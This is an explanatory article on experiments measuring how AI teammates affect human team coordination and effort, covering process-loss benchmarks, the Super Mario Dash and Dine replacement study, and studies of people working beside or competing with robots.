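# Experimental evidence that AI disrupts team coordination and lowers team performance

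## How experiments measure coordination and team performance

In a human–AI team, one or more people share a task with an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Researchers have compared such teams with all-human teams in controlled experiments using video games, drone simulators, remote-controlled cars and real business problems. Some of the human–AI teams did worse. In the best-known case, *Super Mario Meets AI* (Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski, 2025), an automated player replaced a person in a video game, and team performance fell even though the automated player was better at the task.

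A team can get worse when a more capable member replaces a less capable one. A football club can sign a striker who scores more goals than the old one and still lose matches, because teammates don't yet know where the new striker will run. Team performance depends on both how good the members are and how well their actions fit together, so experimenters have to measure the two separately to explain a drop in performance.

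### Terms

Coordination means fitting one's actions to those of teammates so that the joint task gets done. Two people carrying a sofa down a staircase coordinate when they turn at the same moment. If they turn in opposite directions and the sofa hits the wall, that is a coordination failure. Experimenters can observe and count such failures, including collisions, duplicated work, and information that one member had but never passed on.

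A routine is a pattern of joint action that team members repeat without discussing it, as when one flatmate always drains the pasta while the other lays the table. Routines need repetition with little variation. *Pre-Analysis Plan for "AI, Organizations, and Tacit Knowledge"* (Perkowski, Dell'Acqua and Kogut, 2019), filed before the data came in, proposed that half of the teams keep the same playing partners for six rounds and the other half change partners every round. Changing partners should stop routines from forming and push the players to talk instead.

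A shared mental model is a common understanding among teammates of the task and of what each member will do. Two parents have one when both know, without asking, who collects the child from school on Tuesdays. Researchers can't observe mental models directly, so they infer them from questionnaires. Bedwell (2019), in *Adaptive Team Performance*, asked team members to rate how strongly each part of the job depended on each other part, on a scale from −4 to 4. Bedwell then measured agreement between teammates by correlation (whether their ratings rose and fell together) and by distance (how close their ratings were). Teams that had lost a member agreed less about the task than intact teams of the same size when measured by distance, but about equally well when measured by correlation, so findings about shared mental models can depend on how agreement is calculated.

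Process loss is the difference between what a team's members are capable of producing together and what they produce. If four friends can each wash ten plates in ten minutes, but they share one sink and finish only twenty-five in that time, their process loss is fifteen plates.

### The additive benchmark

Measuring process loss requires an estimate of what a team could produce given its members' abilities. The simplest estimate is the additive benchmark, which is the sum of the members' solo outputs.

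In an invented example, Ana packs 10 boxes an hour working alone and Ben packs 6, so their additive benchmark is 16. Together they pack 13, because they sometimes reach for the same roll of tape. The manager then replaces Ben with a machine that packs 9 boxes an hour on its own. Ana and the machine together pack 12, because she hesitates when she can't tell which box it will take next, and sometimes both go for the same one.

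| Team | Solo outputs | Additive benchmark | Actual output | Process loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 10 + 6 | 16 | 13 | 3 |
| Ana and the machine | 10 + 9 | 19 | 12 | 7 |

The change in output equals the change in the benchmark minus the change in process loss, or 3 − 4 = −1. The machine's extra ability raised the benchmark by three boxes, but poorer coordination raised process loss by four. If process loss had grown by only two boxes, output would have risen by one, and a manager looking only at output would not have noticed that coordination had got worse.

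The calculation requires a solo score for every member. Perkowski and colleagues planned to have each participant play alone before joining a team, so that a teammate's skill could not affect the score. In *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), participants also did the task individually before working on it in groups of three, which were either all human or included one or two AI members.

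The additive benchmark suits box-packing better than it suits many other jobs. Neither sofa carrier could move the sofa alone, so their benchmark is zero and any success beats it. When each step has to wait for the one before, the slowest member limits the team's output, so adding up solo outputs makes no sense. Solo scores can also overstate what someone could do in a team, because Ana has the whole bench to herself when she works alone. A process loss can also have more than one cause. Ana may be colliding with the machine, or she may be trying less hard now that the machine is there. Distinguishing these causes requires a separate measure of coordination failures or effort.

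### Three ways to bring an AI into a team

Writers on human–AI teams often run together three treatments that do different things to the people involved.

In a replacement design, an AI teammate takes the place of a human member and acts on its own. The team stays the same size but loses whatever that person knew about the others' habits.

Experiments can also add an AI to a team without removing anyone. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a field experiment at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble, participants were randomly assigned to work alone or in pairs, with or without generative AI (software that produces text and other content on request). In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024), teams of three or four people had a voice assistant while they solved a problem together. Any harm in these experiments cannot come from losing a colleague, but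 participants with AI have one more source of suggestions to attend to.

Finally, experiments can give AI assistance to individual team members without replacing anyone. In *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*, 120 pairs of people drove remote-controlled or virtual cars towards each other, with or without software that helped them steer. The software changes how the other driver behaves because it does part of the driving.

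Adding an AI to a team is not always clearly different from giving the team AI assistance, since a chatbot is something like an extra member when a whole group talks to it but a tool when one person consults it privately. The distinction still matters for reading the evidence, because a loss when an AI replaces a team member gives little reason to expect a loss when everyone stays and gets a better tool. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) sorted 53 experimental papers into five quite different types of team and doubted that findings carry over from one type to another. Researchers have used the term "human–AI team" both for a person and a face-recognition system deciding whom to admit to a building and for two people working with an AI to take reconnaissance photographs from the air.

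### Three comparisons

Experiments also need a baseline to show that a team with AI does worse. The most direct baseline is a human-only team doing the same task under the same conditions. This comparison shows whether people would have done better without the AI, and most claims about disrupted coordination rely on it.

Another option is to compare a team with itself before the change. That removes lasting differences between teams, some of which are simply better than others, but it lets in the effects of practice and fatigue. Bedwell's experiment, which involved no AI, is a good illustration. Teams of three ran a simulated emergency-room reception and then sorted patients by urgency, twice. Trios that stayed together improved their average score by 1.87 points between the two rounds. Trios that exchanged one member for an experienced person from another team improved by 0.13. Looked at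 only before and after, the exchange seems harmless. Set against the intact trios, it cost the team about 1.7 points of improvement it would otherwise have made. (The evidence is thin. There were fifteen teams in each group, the difference was significant only on a one-sided test, and the teams with a newcomer had happened to start from a higher score.)

The third reference point is whichever does better alone, the human or the AI. The standard source is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis, or statistical pooling, of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Its 370 effect sizes are measured in Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, so that accuracy in one experiment and speed in another can be compared on a common scale. Humans with AI did better than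 humans alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.23).

AI advice can improve people's performance even when the combination does worse than the AI alone. In one of the pooled experiments, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI alone scored 73%, people alone 81%, and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. Across all the pooled experiments, combinations did better than either people or AI alone where people were stronger (*g* = 0.46), and worse than AI alone where the AI was stronger (*g* = −0.54). In the cases where the AI was stronger, combinations still did much better than people alone (*g* = 0.74).

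*Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) tests whether a human and an AI working together do better, on average, than both the human alone and the AI alone. That is a fair standard for deciding whether to keep a joint arrangement. In all six clinical settings the paper reanalysed, the human and AI together did better than the human alone but worse than the AI alone. On a coding benchmark designed for collaboration, they did better than either alone.

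Most of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis were not generative AI. An update by the same team, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative AI and draws on 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. AI agents searched for, screened and coded the papers. The results are similar to those from 2024. People working with AI performed better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35), though only 171 effect sizes allow the second comparison.

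Neither figure directly measures teamwork between people. The typical experiment in the 2024 set had one person and one AI, and in more than 95% of the systems a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Problems there come from trusting the advice too much or too little, since there is no second person to coordinate with. Riedl and colleagues point out that most research on human–AI teaming still has this one-to-one form. Most of the evidence on coordination therefore comes from the far smaller number of experiments with several people.

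### Random assignment and the new human member

Outside experiments, teams that get an AI differ from teams that do not. A firm may give one to its weakest team to help it, or to its most enthusiastic team because they asked. A later difference in output could then be due to the choice of team as easily as to the AI. Randomly assigning the AI removes this problem because it makes the groups alike on average in skill, mood and everything else, including what the researcher did not measure.

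Measuring average team performance requires a decent number of teams. The number of participants can be misleading because teammates influence one another, so four people on one team do not provide four independent measurements of team performance. The Super Mario experiment was planned with 240 participants, according to its entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2019), a public register of randomised trials in economics. That came to 60 teams of four, or ten teams in each of six conditions.

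When an experiment replaces a human teammate with an AI, the team loses a familiar colleague and gains an unfamiliar one that is also a machine. Any of these changes could lower the team's performance, and even perfect randomisation of the replacement can't show which of them did.

In *You Can't Put Old Wine in New Bottles*, McCarter and Sheremeta (2013) had 192 students play a "weakest-link" game in groups of four, without AI. Each player silently picked a number from 1 to 7, and their pay depended on that number and the lowest number in the group. If everyone picked 7, each earned $6.50. A player who picked 7 while somebody else picked 1 earned 50 cents, whereas picking 1 guaranteed $3.50. Picking a high number therefore paid off only if the rest of the group also picked high numbers. The researchers measured coordination by the average number chosen.

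After ten periods, some groups stayed the same and others swapped two members with another group. The unchanged groups then chose 6.85 on average, and the groups with newcomers chose 5.86. Groups with newcomers also reported less trust in a questionnaire just before play resumed. Unexpectedly, players in groups that had done poorly before expected less of the remaining old member than of the newcomers. Showing everyone the others' past choices raised the average to 6.38. The main analysis treats each student as a separate observation although there were only twelve groups per condition, so it probably overstates the precision, but a gap of about one point on a seven-point scale is hard to dismiss.

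A replacement experiment therefore needs a group of teams that receive a new human. In July 2019, the registry entry for the Super Mario study listed teams that would get an AI and teams that would get a new person. By October, it also listed teams that would keep their members. Comparing all three groups separates the effect of any newcomer from the effect of the newcomer being a machine. Suppose that after the change, the intact packing teams pack 14 boxes an hour, those with a new human 12, and those with a machine 11. Replacing a teammate with a machine lowered output by three boxes an hour. Two of those would have been lost with any newcomer, and one was lost because the newcomer was this machine. Without the new-human teams, researchers would attribute the loss of all three to the AI.

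The size of that last difference also depends on who the new human is. If the machine packs faster than the average recruit, the two kinds of team could produce the same output even though the machine works less well with its teammates, because its speed makes up for it. Researchers can use the solo scores to check for this.

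## Replacing a teammate with a better player: the Super Mario experiment

Bruce Kogut, a professor at Columbia Business School, and two doctoral students there, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and Patryk Perkowski, wanted to know what happens inside a team when a machine takes over one member's job. Earlier research had mostly looked at how AI affects individual workers or whole companies. They planned to run their experiment from October 2019 to February 2020, according to the AEA RCT Registry, and the *Review of Economics and Statistics* published the results in July 2025. Their AI was the game's own computer-controlled player, which collects things quickly but can't talk. It is older than ChatGPT and isn't a language model.

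### The game and the "firm"

The participants played Dash and Dine, a game within *Super Mario Party* on the Nintendo Switch. Players have one minute to run their characters to a table and collect the fruit and vegetables for a recipe. Kogut told Harvard Business Review in 2024 that the game demands more thought and motivates people better than a typical office task. It is also easy to learn, most participants had never played it, and the console could supply a replacement player immediately.

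Each participant first played four one-minute rounds alone, and the researchers combined the scores into an index of skill. They then put two pairs in a room with one large television and four controllers. In the 2019 plan, "team" means all four players, but in the later accounts it means each pair, and the four players together are a "firm".

Players had to coordinate with both their partner and the other pair. Partners needed to divide up the recipe, because if both ran for the same carrot, one wasted the trip. They also had to avoid the other pair, since all four characters shared a screen and could crash into one another. Every crash took time away from a round that lasted only sixty seconds.

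The firms played twelve rounds. After the sixth, the researchers replaced one person in some of the firms with the computer player, which left those firms with one human-machine team and one team of two people. In a second group of firms, all four members stayed, and in a third, a new person replaced one member. The whole team earned a bonus if it did well, so the remaining partner could earn more with a better teammate.

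Perkowski and colleagues planned a nine-question survey after round six and another after round twelve. Both covered trust and effort. The first also covered tacit knowledge (know-how that people use but find hard to put into words), and the second also covered attitudes to AI. Asking about trust twice makes it possible to compare how it changed in firms that got a machine and in firms that didn't.

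In all, 110 two-person teams took part. That makes 55 firms, slightly fewer than the 60 in the plan.

### Better alone, worse together

When they played alone, the computer players collected an average of 7.5 ingredients per round, 17% more than the humans' 6.4. Only 3% of the participants did better than the AI, and even in its worst rounds the AI did better than 30% of them.

In the first round after the change, teams with an AI collected 8% fewer ingredients than teams that had kept their original members. The gap was about half as large over the next four rounds and disappeared in the last round. Over all six rounds, it averaged about 4%.

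Harvard Business Review also puts the loss at three ingredients over the six rounds. We can use that figure to roughly estimate how much the human-only teams collected, which isn't in the interview. Losing 8% in one round, 4% in four rounds and nothing in one adds up to 24% of one round's output. If that is three ingredients, a human-only team collected about 12.5 per round. The estimate is loose because "three" could be rounded from anything between 2.5 and 3.5, but it is close to what two average people would collect in total if each did as well as they had alone.

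### How much ability went unused

The additive benchmark helps show how large the loss was compared with what the team members could do. The calculation below is an illustration, not a result from the paper. Two average people have a benchmark of 6.4 + 6.4 = 12.8 ingredients per round. An average person and the AI have a benchmark of 6.4 + 7.5 = 13.9. If the human-only teams collected exactly 12.8, and so had no process loss, the teams with an AI would have done as follows.

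| Round after the change | Gap to human-only teams | Ingredients collected | Shortfall from 13.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8% | 11.8 | 2.1 (15%) |
| Second to fifth | about 4% | 12.3 | 1.6 (12%) |
| Sixth | none | 12.8 | 1.1 (8%) |

In the first round, output fell by about one ingredient even though the benchmark had risen by 1.1, so process loss grew by about 2.1. This result hardly depends on the assumption that human-only teams had no process loss. If human-only teams had collected only 10 ingredients per round, an 8% drop would have meant 0.8 fewer ingredients for the teams with an AI, and process loss would still have grown by 1.9.

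The bottom row makes the recovery look less complete. By the end, teams with an AI had only caught up with human-only teams, although their better player should have put them about one ingredient ahead.

That conclusion assumes that solo scores carry over to a shared screen, and they may not. If the computer player's advantage is mostly speed, a crowded screen could cancel much of it. The AI might also pick up ingredients that its partner would otherwise have collected.

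A crowded screen could explain why the AI's extra speed didn't help, but not why teams with an AI did worse than human-only teams, which played on the same screen.

### Collisions, routines and effort

People in teams with an AI bumped into their teammates more often and were worse at anticipating their movements, according to Columbia Business School's *Understanding how AI affects team performance*. Dell'Acqua and colleagues also list an increase in coordination failures among their main results. The collisions are the best evidence that the teams had a coordination problem, because researchers can see them on the screen, whereas they have to ask people about trust. A faster player would cross teammates' paths more often even if the team coordinated equally well, so extra running may explain some of the additional collisions. But extra running should also have brought in more ingredients,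 and these teams collected fewer.

The computer player's silence may have contributed. Two people playing together can call out "I'll get the tomato", and Perkowski and colleagues described Dash and Dine as a game in which players need to communicate. A firm that got the AI lost someone to talk to as well as a familiar partner, so an AI that could talk might do less damage.

Teams may also have lost their routines. After six rounds, two partners might have fallen into a pattern, with one taking the left side of the table and the other the right. The computer player doesn't follow that pattern. The 2019 plan included a test of this idea, a comparison between fixed and alternating partners. Perkowski and colleagues predicted that firms with fixed pairs would talk less and score more at first, then lose more when the AI arrived because they had more routines to lose. Neither the published article's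 abstract nor the interviews with Kogut and Dell'Acqua mention the comparison. Broken routines are a plausible cause of the drop, but the evidence from the collisions is much stronger.

People may also have tried less hard. In the surveys, participants reported less trust and effort with an AI on the team, and 84% preferred their human teammates, even though the AI was the better player and a good team result earned them a bonus. According to Kogut, teams become less sociable when an AI joins, which lowers motivation, effort and trust. A machine partner may weaken social incentives, such as not wanting to let a teammate down. Experiments with robots have tested this more directly.

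Columbia Business School also reports that the human players became less productive individually after the AI joined. They may have made less effort, or the AI may have blocked their way or taken the last onion before they got to it.

The preference for human teammates is also hard to interpret, because someone who had played six rounds with one person and then lost that teammate might prefer a familiar partner to any new one, whether human or AI.

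The timing of the surveys suggests that distrust didn't cause the whole drop. Participants were more suspicious of AI after playing with it than before, and the final survey came after round twelve, when the gap in output had closed. If distrust had been the main cause, the gap should have lasted as long as the distrust did. Distrust or low effort could still explain why teams with a better player only caught up.

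### The all-human team on the same screen

Kogut says that in the first round after the change, about half of the firms' loss came from the all-human pairs that shared a screen with a human–AI pair. If each of a firm's two pairs normally collected 12.8 ingredients and lost 8%, the firm would have lost about two ingredients per round, and a manager who looked only at the human–AI pair would have noticed one of them.

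The people in these pairs kept their human partners, so they didn't have to divide up a recipe with the AI or depend on it for their own score in the same way. But one of the four characters on their screen now moved differently, and they had to avoid crashing into it. This spillover suggests that the AI disrupted coordination across the whole firm, not just between the AI and its partner. Some of the drop may have had a different cause, since seeing a machine replace someone could distract or discourage even people who never run into it.

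Spillover also makes the harm harder to measure. The July 2019 plan proposed to estimate the effect of the AI with this equation:

y = β₀ + β₁ × Tacit + β₂ × AI + β₃ × (Tacit × AI) + ε

Here *y* is the score of one pair in one round. *Tacit* is 1 in firms with fixed partners and 0 in firms where partners alternate. *AI* is 1 if the pair includes the AI in that round and 0 otherwise. The coefficient β₂ is the effect of the AI in firms with alternating partners, and β₃ is the additional effect in firms with fixed partners. The error term ε covers everything else that makes scores vary.

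In this equation, an all-human team in the same firm as an AI has an *AI* value of 0, so it is treated as unaffected by the AI. Suppose that teams with an AI collect 11.8 ingredients, their all-human neighbours also collect 11.8, and teams in firms without an AI collect 12.8. The true loss is one ingredient, but if the comparison group contains equal numbers of neighbours and unaffected teams, it averages 12.3 and the loss appears to be only half an ingredient. The plan therefore included a further analysis with a separate variable for the neighbours.

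The same problem could affect the 8% figure. Harvard Business Review compares the teams that got an AI with "teams that had kept their original members", and the neighbouring pairs had kept theirs too. If the comparison group included those pairs, the real loss was larger than 8%.

### Why skilled players coped better

The loss occurred mainly in teams with low or medium skill, as measured by the solo test, and was larger for teams with weaker players. Highly skilled teams collected slightly more ingredients after an AI joined them.

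The weak teams lost the most, even though, judging by solo scores alone, they should have gained the most from the AI. For example, if two weak players collect 5 ingredients each when playing alone and the AI collects 7.5, replacing one of them with the AI raises the pair's benchmark from 10 to 12.5. If two strong players collect 7.5 each, the same replacement leaves their benchmark at 15.

One possible reason is that skilled players can control their own character without much thought, which leaves them enough attention to watch where the AI is going, much as an experienced driver can watch for a cyclist while changing gear. This explanation fits Kogut's statement that highly skilled players adapted better whether the AI was on their own team or the neighbouring one.

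Columbia Business School suggests instead that skilled teams had routines that made it easier to incorporate the AI. This is hard to reconcile with the 2019 plan's prediction that teams with stronger routines would lose more. Both could be true if they involve different kinds of routine. "I take the left, you take the right" works only if the partner knows about it, whereas "take the nearest thing that nobody else is heading for" works with anyone. It isn't clear from the published abstract which kind the skilled teams used.

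Skilled players may also have spent more time playing video games with computer-controlled characters. The researchers randomly assigned the AI but couldn't randomly assign skill, so anything that tends to come with skill might explain the difference.

Perkowski and colleagues planned to compare skill levels before they collected any data, so it is less likely that they tried many ways of dividing up the teams and reported the one that worked. But the plan didn't specify the cutoffs between skill levels, and the groups must have been small. If a third of the 55 firms got an AI, as planned, that would be about 18, or six at each skill level if the levels were of equal size. Kogut advises managers to partner AI only with their most skilled workers. The larger losses among weaker players give some support to that advice, but a slight gain in a handful of firms is weak evidence that skilled workers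 would benefit.

### From the 2019 plan to the published paper

The researchers changed the design before starting the main experiment, and the published abstract covers only part of what they had planned.

| | July 2019 plan | October 2019 plan | Published accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement after round six | AI or new person | AI, new person or no replacement | AI compared with no replacement |
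| Fixed or alternating partners | Both | Both | Not mentioned |
| Coordinating ability of the AI | Strong or weak | Possibly strong, medium or weak | No comparison mentioned |
| Rounds | 15 | 12 | 12 |
| Size | 320 people | 240 people | 110 two-person teams |

Adding firms that kept all their members was a clear improvement. Without them, the researchers could have compared an AI with a new person, but they couldn't have measured how much bringing in either one lowered performance.

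The console's player may be good at collecting ingredients but bad at keeping out of people's way. If a version that coordinated better had caused no loss, the problem would have been this particular program rather than working with a machine in general. Perkowski and colleagues had presented versions with a stronger or weaker AI as a possible extension, so leaving them out would not have broken the plan. But the results come from one game and, as far as the published abstract indicates, one kind of computer player, so they are a narrow basis for conclusions about AI teammates in general.

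The comparison between fixed and alternating partners would also have helped test some practical advice. Kogut thinks firms may find it easier to bring in AI if they write down their procedures. The plan was based on a similar assumption, that a machine can more easily replace a person when the team's knowledge is explicit. A smaller loss in firms with alternating partners would have supported Kogut's advice. The abstract doesn't report this comparison, so the advice has no reported result to support it. The omission doesn't show that the comparison failed, because an abstract has room for only a few results.

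### Would a new person have caused the same loss?

The 8% gap is between teams that got an AI and teams that didn't change. Any newcomer might have caused part of that gap, and only a comparison with the firms that received a new person could show how much.

The researchers did run this part of the experiment. An earlier abstract by Dell'Acqua and colleagues says they randomly introduced both automated players and "new hires". Dell'Acqua's doctoral dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence in Organizations* (2022), also describes the experiment as a study of AI agents and new human members. The published article's abstract mentions only the automated players. None of the three gives a result for the firms with a new person.

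Harvard Business Review asked Kogut whether the loss might have come from any disruption, "whether by a new AI player or a new human one". Kogut accepted that losing a colleague disrupts routines, but said that only the AI had extended the disruption to the neighbouring all-human teams. If the numbers support this, it is a real difference between an AI and a new person, but he gave none for the firms that got a new person. Dell'Acqua said in an interview for Dropbox's *What happens when AI joins your team?* (2025) that a new human teammate inevitably causes some disruption, but he didn't give a figure either.

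These accounts therefore don't establish how much of the 8% loss was due to the AI. A new person probably caused at least some loss, since experiments without AI by Bedwell and by McCarter and Sheremeta found that groups with newcomers did worse than groups that stayed together.

Even if a new person had lowered output by as much as the AI did, that wouldn't show that the AI coordinated as well as a person. An average new person has a solo score of 6.4, so the benchmark for a team with that person stays at 12.8, while the benchmark with the AI is 13.9. In the illustration above, process loss grew by 2.1 ingredients when the AI joined. For a new person to cause the same increase, the team's output would have to fall from 12.8 to 10.7, or by about 16%. A smaller drop would suggest that the AI fitted in worse than a new person, although its ability partly made up for the poorer fit. This again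 assumes that solo scores carry over to the shared screen.

The University of Newcastle's *The best team player* (2023) suggests that an AI can be a worse partner than a person of equal skill. In its experiment, which used a task like the arcade game Pong, the researchers matched the AI's skill to that of the human players. Teams of two people still did better than teams of one person and an AI, and the people were better at understanding their partner and adjusting to them. This makes it more plausible that the AI itself caused some of the loss in the Super Mario experiment, but it can't show how much, because the games and the computer players were different.

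### A short loss or a lasting one?

Teams played for only six minutes after the change, and the largest loss lasted one minute. The computer player probably didn't improve over that time, because characters of this kind normally follow a fixed program. The people probably did most of the adapting, perhaps by learning which way the machine tended to run. The recovery is encouraging because it happened without training or a better AI.

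Kogut argues that even a temporary loss of 4% matters to a large company running several AI projects at once. Whether it does depends on how long people take to adapt outside the laboratory, which the experiment didn't measure. Office workers may need months to get used to a new system, but they may also have manuals, training and colleagues who already know how it works. A round of Dash and Dine also has no lasting consequences, whereas a mistake in a hospital or a factory during the first week can do harm that later improvement doesn't undo.

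Dell'Acqua, who later worked on the Procter & Gamble experiment, treats the early loss as part of adjusting to the AI. The Dropbox interview compares this with American factories, which first used electricity simply to replace steam power and then took thirty years to reorganise production around it. On this view, teams with an AI might overtake human-only teams once people learn to make full use of it.

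The results are compatible with that, since the gap shrank from 8% to about 4% and then to nothing. But being level in one round is weak evidence that the teams would later have pulled ahead. They may have reached the most that players can collect in a minute on a crowded screen, or their members may have been trying less hard than before. Under the July 2019 plan, they would have played nine rounds with the AI instead of six, and the extra three could have shown whether they kept improving.

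## Working less hard beside a machine

In the Super Mario experiment, Dell'Acqua and colleagues found both less effort and more coordination failures, so it is hard to tell how much each reduced output. The effect of effort is easier to isolate if people do a job that needs almost no coordination and a machine as good as the average person replaces one of them. If the others then produce less, neither coordination failures nor a weaker colleague can explain the drop.

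In *Rac(g)e Against the Machine?*, Corgnet, Hernán-Gonzalez and Mateo (2019) ran such an experiment with 192 people at a US university. The journal version, *Peer effects in an automated world* (Corgnet, Hernán-González and Mateo, 2023), reports the same main result but calls the machine an algorithm instead of a robot, which fits better because it was a program with no body.

### A production line on a screen

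Three workers took turns colouring in a grid of 49 cells to match a pattern. One filled in the blue cells, the next the yellow ones and the last the green ones. Each had 12 seconds, after which the computer passed the grid on, finished or not. Each five-minute period had 23 grids, and workers played five periods, with new groupmates and a new place in the line each time. A correct cell was worth one cent, a wrong cell cost one cent, and a blank cell was worth nothing.

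Because each worker had a separate colour, a slow worker didn't hold up the next one. A careless worker could fill in a cell that belonged to someone else, but only 1.5% of the filled cells were wrong.

For half of the participants, a robot took one of the three places. It matched the average person in the all-human lines in how often it coloured cells correctly, coloured them wrongly or left them blank. The instructions included a warning that it could make mistakes, and the screen showed its place in the line.

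Half of the participants received a piece rate, earning the value of their own cells. The others received team pay, a third of what the whole line produced, including the robot's part. That made four combinations of pay and colleagues, with 48 people in each.

People who worked with a robot produced 8.3 cents less per period than people in all-human lines. The regression in the 2019 paper implies that a typical person produced roughly 350 cents per period, so the loss was a little over 2%. The loss was 9.6 cents under team pay and 7.5 cents under the piece rate. Corgnet and colleagues stress the loss under team pay, but the two figures are too close and too imprecise to show that team pay made the loss larger. Only the combined loss of 8.3 cents is statistically significant at the 5% level.

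People were already getting more than 90% of the possible value from their cells, which left little room for effort to vary. The loss could be larger in a job that makes slacking easier.

### Altruism, social pressure and envy

Corgnet and colleagues explain the loss by social incentives. Their model adds other people's pay to the usual trade-off between money and effort. For a line of three, it says that worker *i* tries to maximise

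Uᵢ = yᵢ − C(eᵢ) + Σ(ξⱼ + χⱼ)yⱼ − ½Σα·max(yⱼ − yᵢ, 0) − ½Σβ·max(yᵢ − yⱼ, 0)

Here *yᵢ* is the worker's own pay, C(*eᵢ*) is the cost of effort, and each sum runs over the two colleagues. Altruism, ξ, is how much the worker values a colleague's pay. Social pressure, χ, is the wish not to be seen costing a colleague money, and it applies only to colleagues further down the line, who can see the worker's grid. Envy, α, is the discomfort of earning less than a colleague, and shame, β, is the discomfort of earning more. Corgnet and colleagues assume all four are zero towards a robot.

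Suppose Maria could produce three more cents by concentrating harder. Under team pay, she and her two colleagues would each get one cent. If she cares only about herself, the extra work is worth one cent to her. If she values a colleague's cent at 0.3 of her own, it is worth 1.6 cents. If a robot replaces one colleague, nobody benefits from the robot's cent, so the same work is worth only 1.3 cents to her. If she also dislikes letting down the person who receives her grid, she loses that motive when the robot receives it instead.

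Under the piece rate, Maria keeps all three cents and her colleagues' pay doesn't change, so altruism and social pressure give her no reason to work harder, but envy can. If both colleagues earn more than she does and α is 0.4, each extra cent she earns is worth 1.4 cents to her, because it also narrows her pay gap with each of them. If a robot replaces one of them, it is worth 1.2 cents. Under team pay everyone earns the same, so envy has no effect.

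The two pay schemes therefore help to separate the motives. After the task, Corgnet and colleagues also asked participants to make four choices about dividing money with another person. They classed people as altruistic if they chose the option that gave the other person more in at least three of the four choices, and as envious if they refused to end up with less than the other person. About 44% were altruistic and 37% envious. To test social pressure, the researchers compared people in the middle of a line with a robot who were followed by a person with those who were followed by the robot.

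| Motive | Pay scheme | Comparison | Difference in cents per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism | Team pay | Robot line against all-human line | Altruists −15.8, others −6.0 |
| Envy | Piece rate | Robot line against all-human line | Envious −18.6, others +0.2 |
| Social pressure | Team pay | Person next against robot next | +35.5 |
| Social pressure | Piece rate | Person next against robot next | +5.4 |

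The evidence for social pressure is the strongest, because chance decided who came next in the line. The effect of 35.5 cents is compatible with an average loss of 9.6 cents, because only about one in six of the human places in these lines was a middle place with the robot next. Averaged over all the human places, the effect is about six cents. However, the comparison changes both neighbours at once, because with only one robot in the line, a middle worker who had a person next always had the robot before them.

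The evidence that altruism matters is weaker, because the estimated loss among non-altruists is so imprecise that it could easily be as large as the loss among altruists. The gap between envious and other workers is clearer. Both comparisons depend on a questionnaire that people filled in after working with a robot or with other people, and that experience may have affected their answers.

People in the two kinds of line reported the same levels of pleasure, arousal and control. They seem to have been indifferent to the robot, rather than angry at it as the title suggests. Envious people who would compete with a colleague saw no point in competing with a program.

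Knowledge at Wharton, a business-school publication, describes a related theoretical model by Yildirim and co-authors. In the model, team bonuses and contests between employees both give people a reason to watch how hard their colleagues work. Replacing one of two colleagues with a machine removes this mutual monitoring, so the remaining person has less reason to work hard.

### How much better the machine has to be

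The robot in this experiment was no better than the person it replaced, so the line produced less. A better robot could make up the difference. The table uses rounded figures of 350 cents per person and a loss of 8 cents for each person who works with a robot, and the better robots in it are hypothetical.

| Third member of the line | The two people | Third member's output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
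| A person | 350 + 350 | 350 | 1,050 |
| An average robot | 342 + 342 | 350 | 1,034 |
| A better robot | 342 + 342 | 360 | 1,044 |
| A nearly perfect robot | 342 + 342 | 366 | 1,050 |

A manager who tested the 360-cent robot on its own would expect the line to gain 10 cents, but the line would lose 6. The robot needs to produce 366 cents to break even, and the most any worker could produce was about 376. This range is narrow because people were already good at the task. A machine twice as fast as a person would easily make up for a 2% loss of effort.

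In a bigger team, more people can work less hard. If nine people each produced 8 cents less, the machine would have to add 72 cents to make up for it. Each person's output would probably fall by less than 8 cents, since each would still have eight human colleagues.

The table also rests on the assumption that people reduce their effort by the same amount whether they work beside an average robot or a very good one. Corgnet and colleagues didn't vary the robot's ability, but other researchers have.

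### Competing with a faster robot

In *Monetary-Incentive Competition between Humans and Robots* (Kshirsagar, Dreyfuss and colleagues, 2019), 60 people each competed with a robot arm for money. In each of ten two-minute rounds, the person and the robot separately counted the letter G in strings of text and put a block in the bin for the right number. The robot's speed changed at random between rounds, and people knew its projected score before they started.

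The chance of winning the round's prize, which was between 10 cents and $3.80, was

p = (human score − robot score + 50) / 100

One more correct answer raised the chance of winning by one percentage point, however fast the robot was. Someone who cared only about expected winnings had no reason to work less hard against a fast robot.

People slowed down slightly. When the robot's score rose from 5 to 45, the human score fell by 1.72 points, or 8.4% of the average. People rated the faster robot as more competent but liked it less, and they became less confident in their own ability even though their task hadn't changed.

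Kshirsagar and colleagues had predicted the slowdown from loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains. Losing is more disappointing to someone who expected to win. In the model, a chance *p* of winning a $2 prize is worth *p*² × $2 to a person who feels disappointment twice as strongly as a pleasant surprise. With a score of 20, this person has a 60% chance against a robot that scores 10 and a 30% chance against one that scores 40. One more correct answer raises either chance by one percentage point, which is worth 2.4 cents against the slow robot and 1.2 cents against the fast one.

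The results support this only in part. If people slow down because they care less about a prize they expect to lose, they should slow down more when the prize is larger. They didn't, and the size of the prize had no detectable effect on their scores. Every five seconds, a robotic voice announced the chance of winning, which may have drawn attention away from the money.

Any strong competitor, human or machine, might discourage people and so cause the slowdown. Kshirsagar and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment by Gill and Prowse in which people competed with other people. Each extra point by the human opponent lowered a person's score by 0.045, close to the 0.043 for each extra point by the robot, though the two experiments used different tasks.

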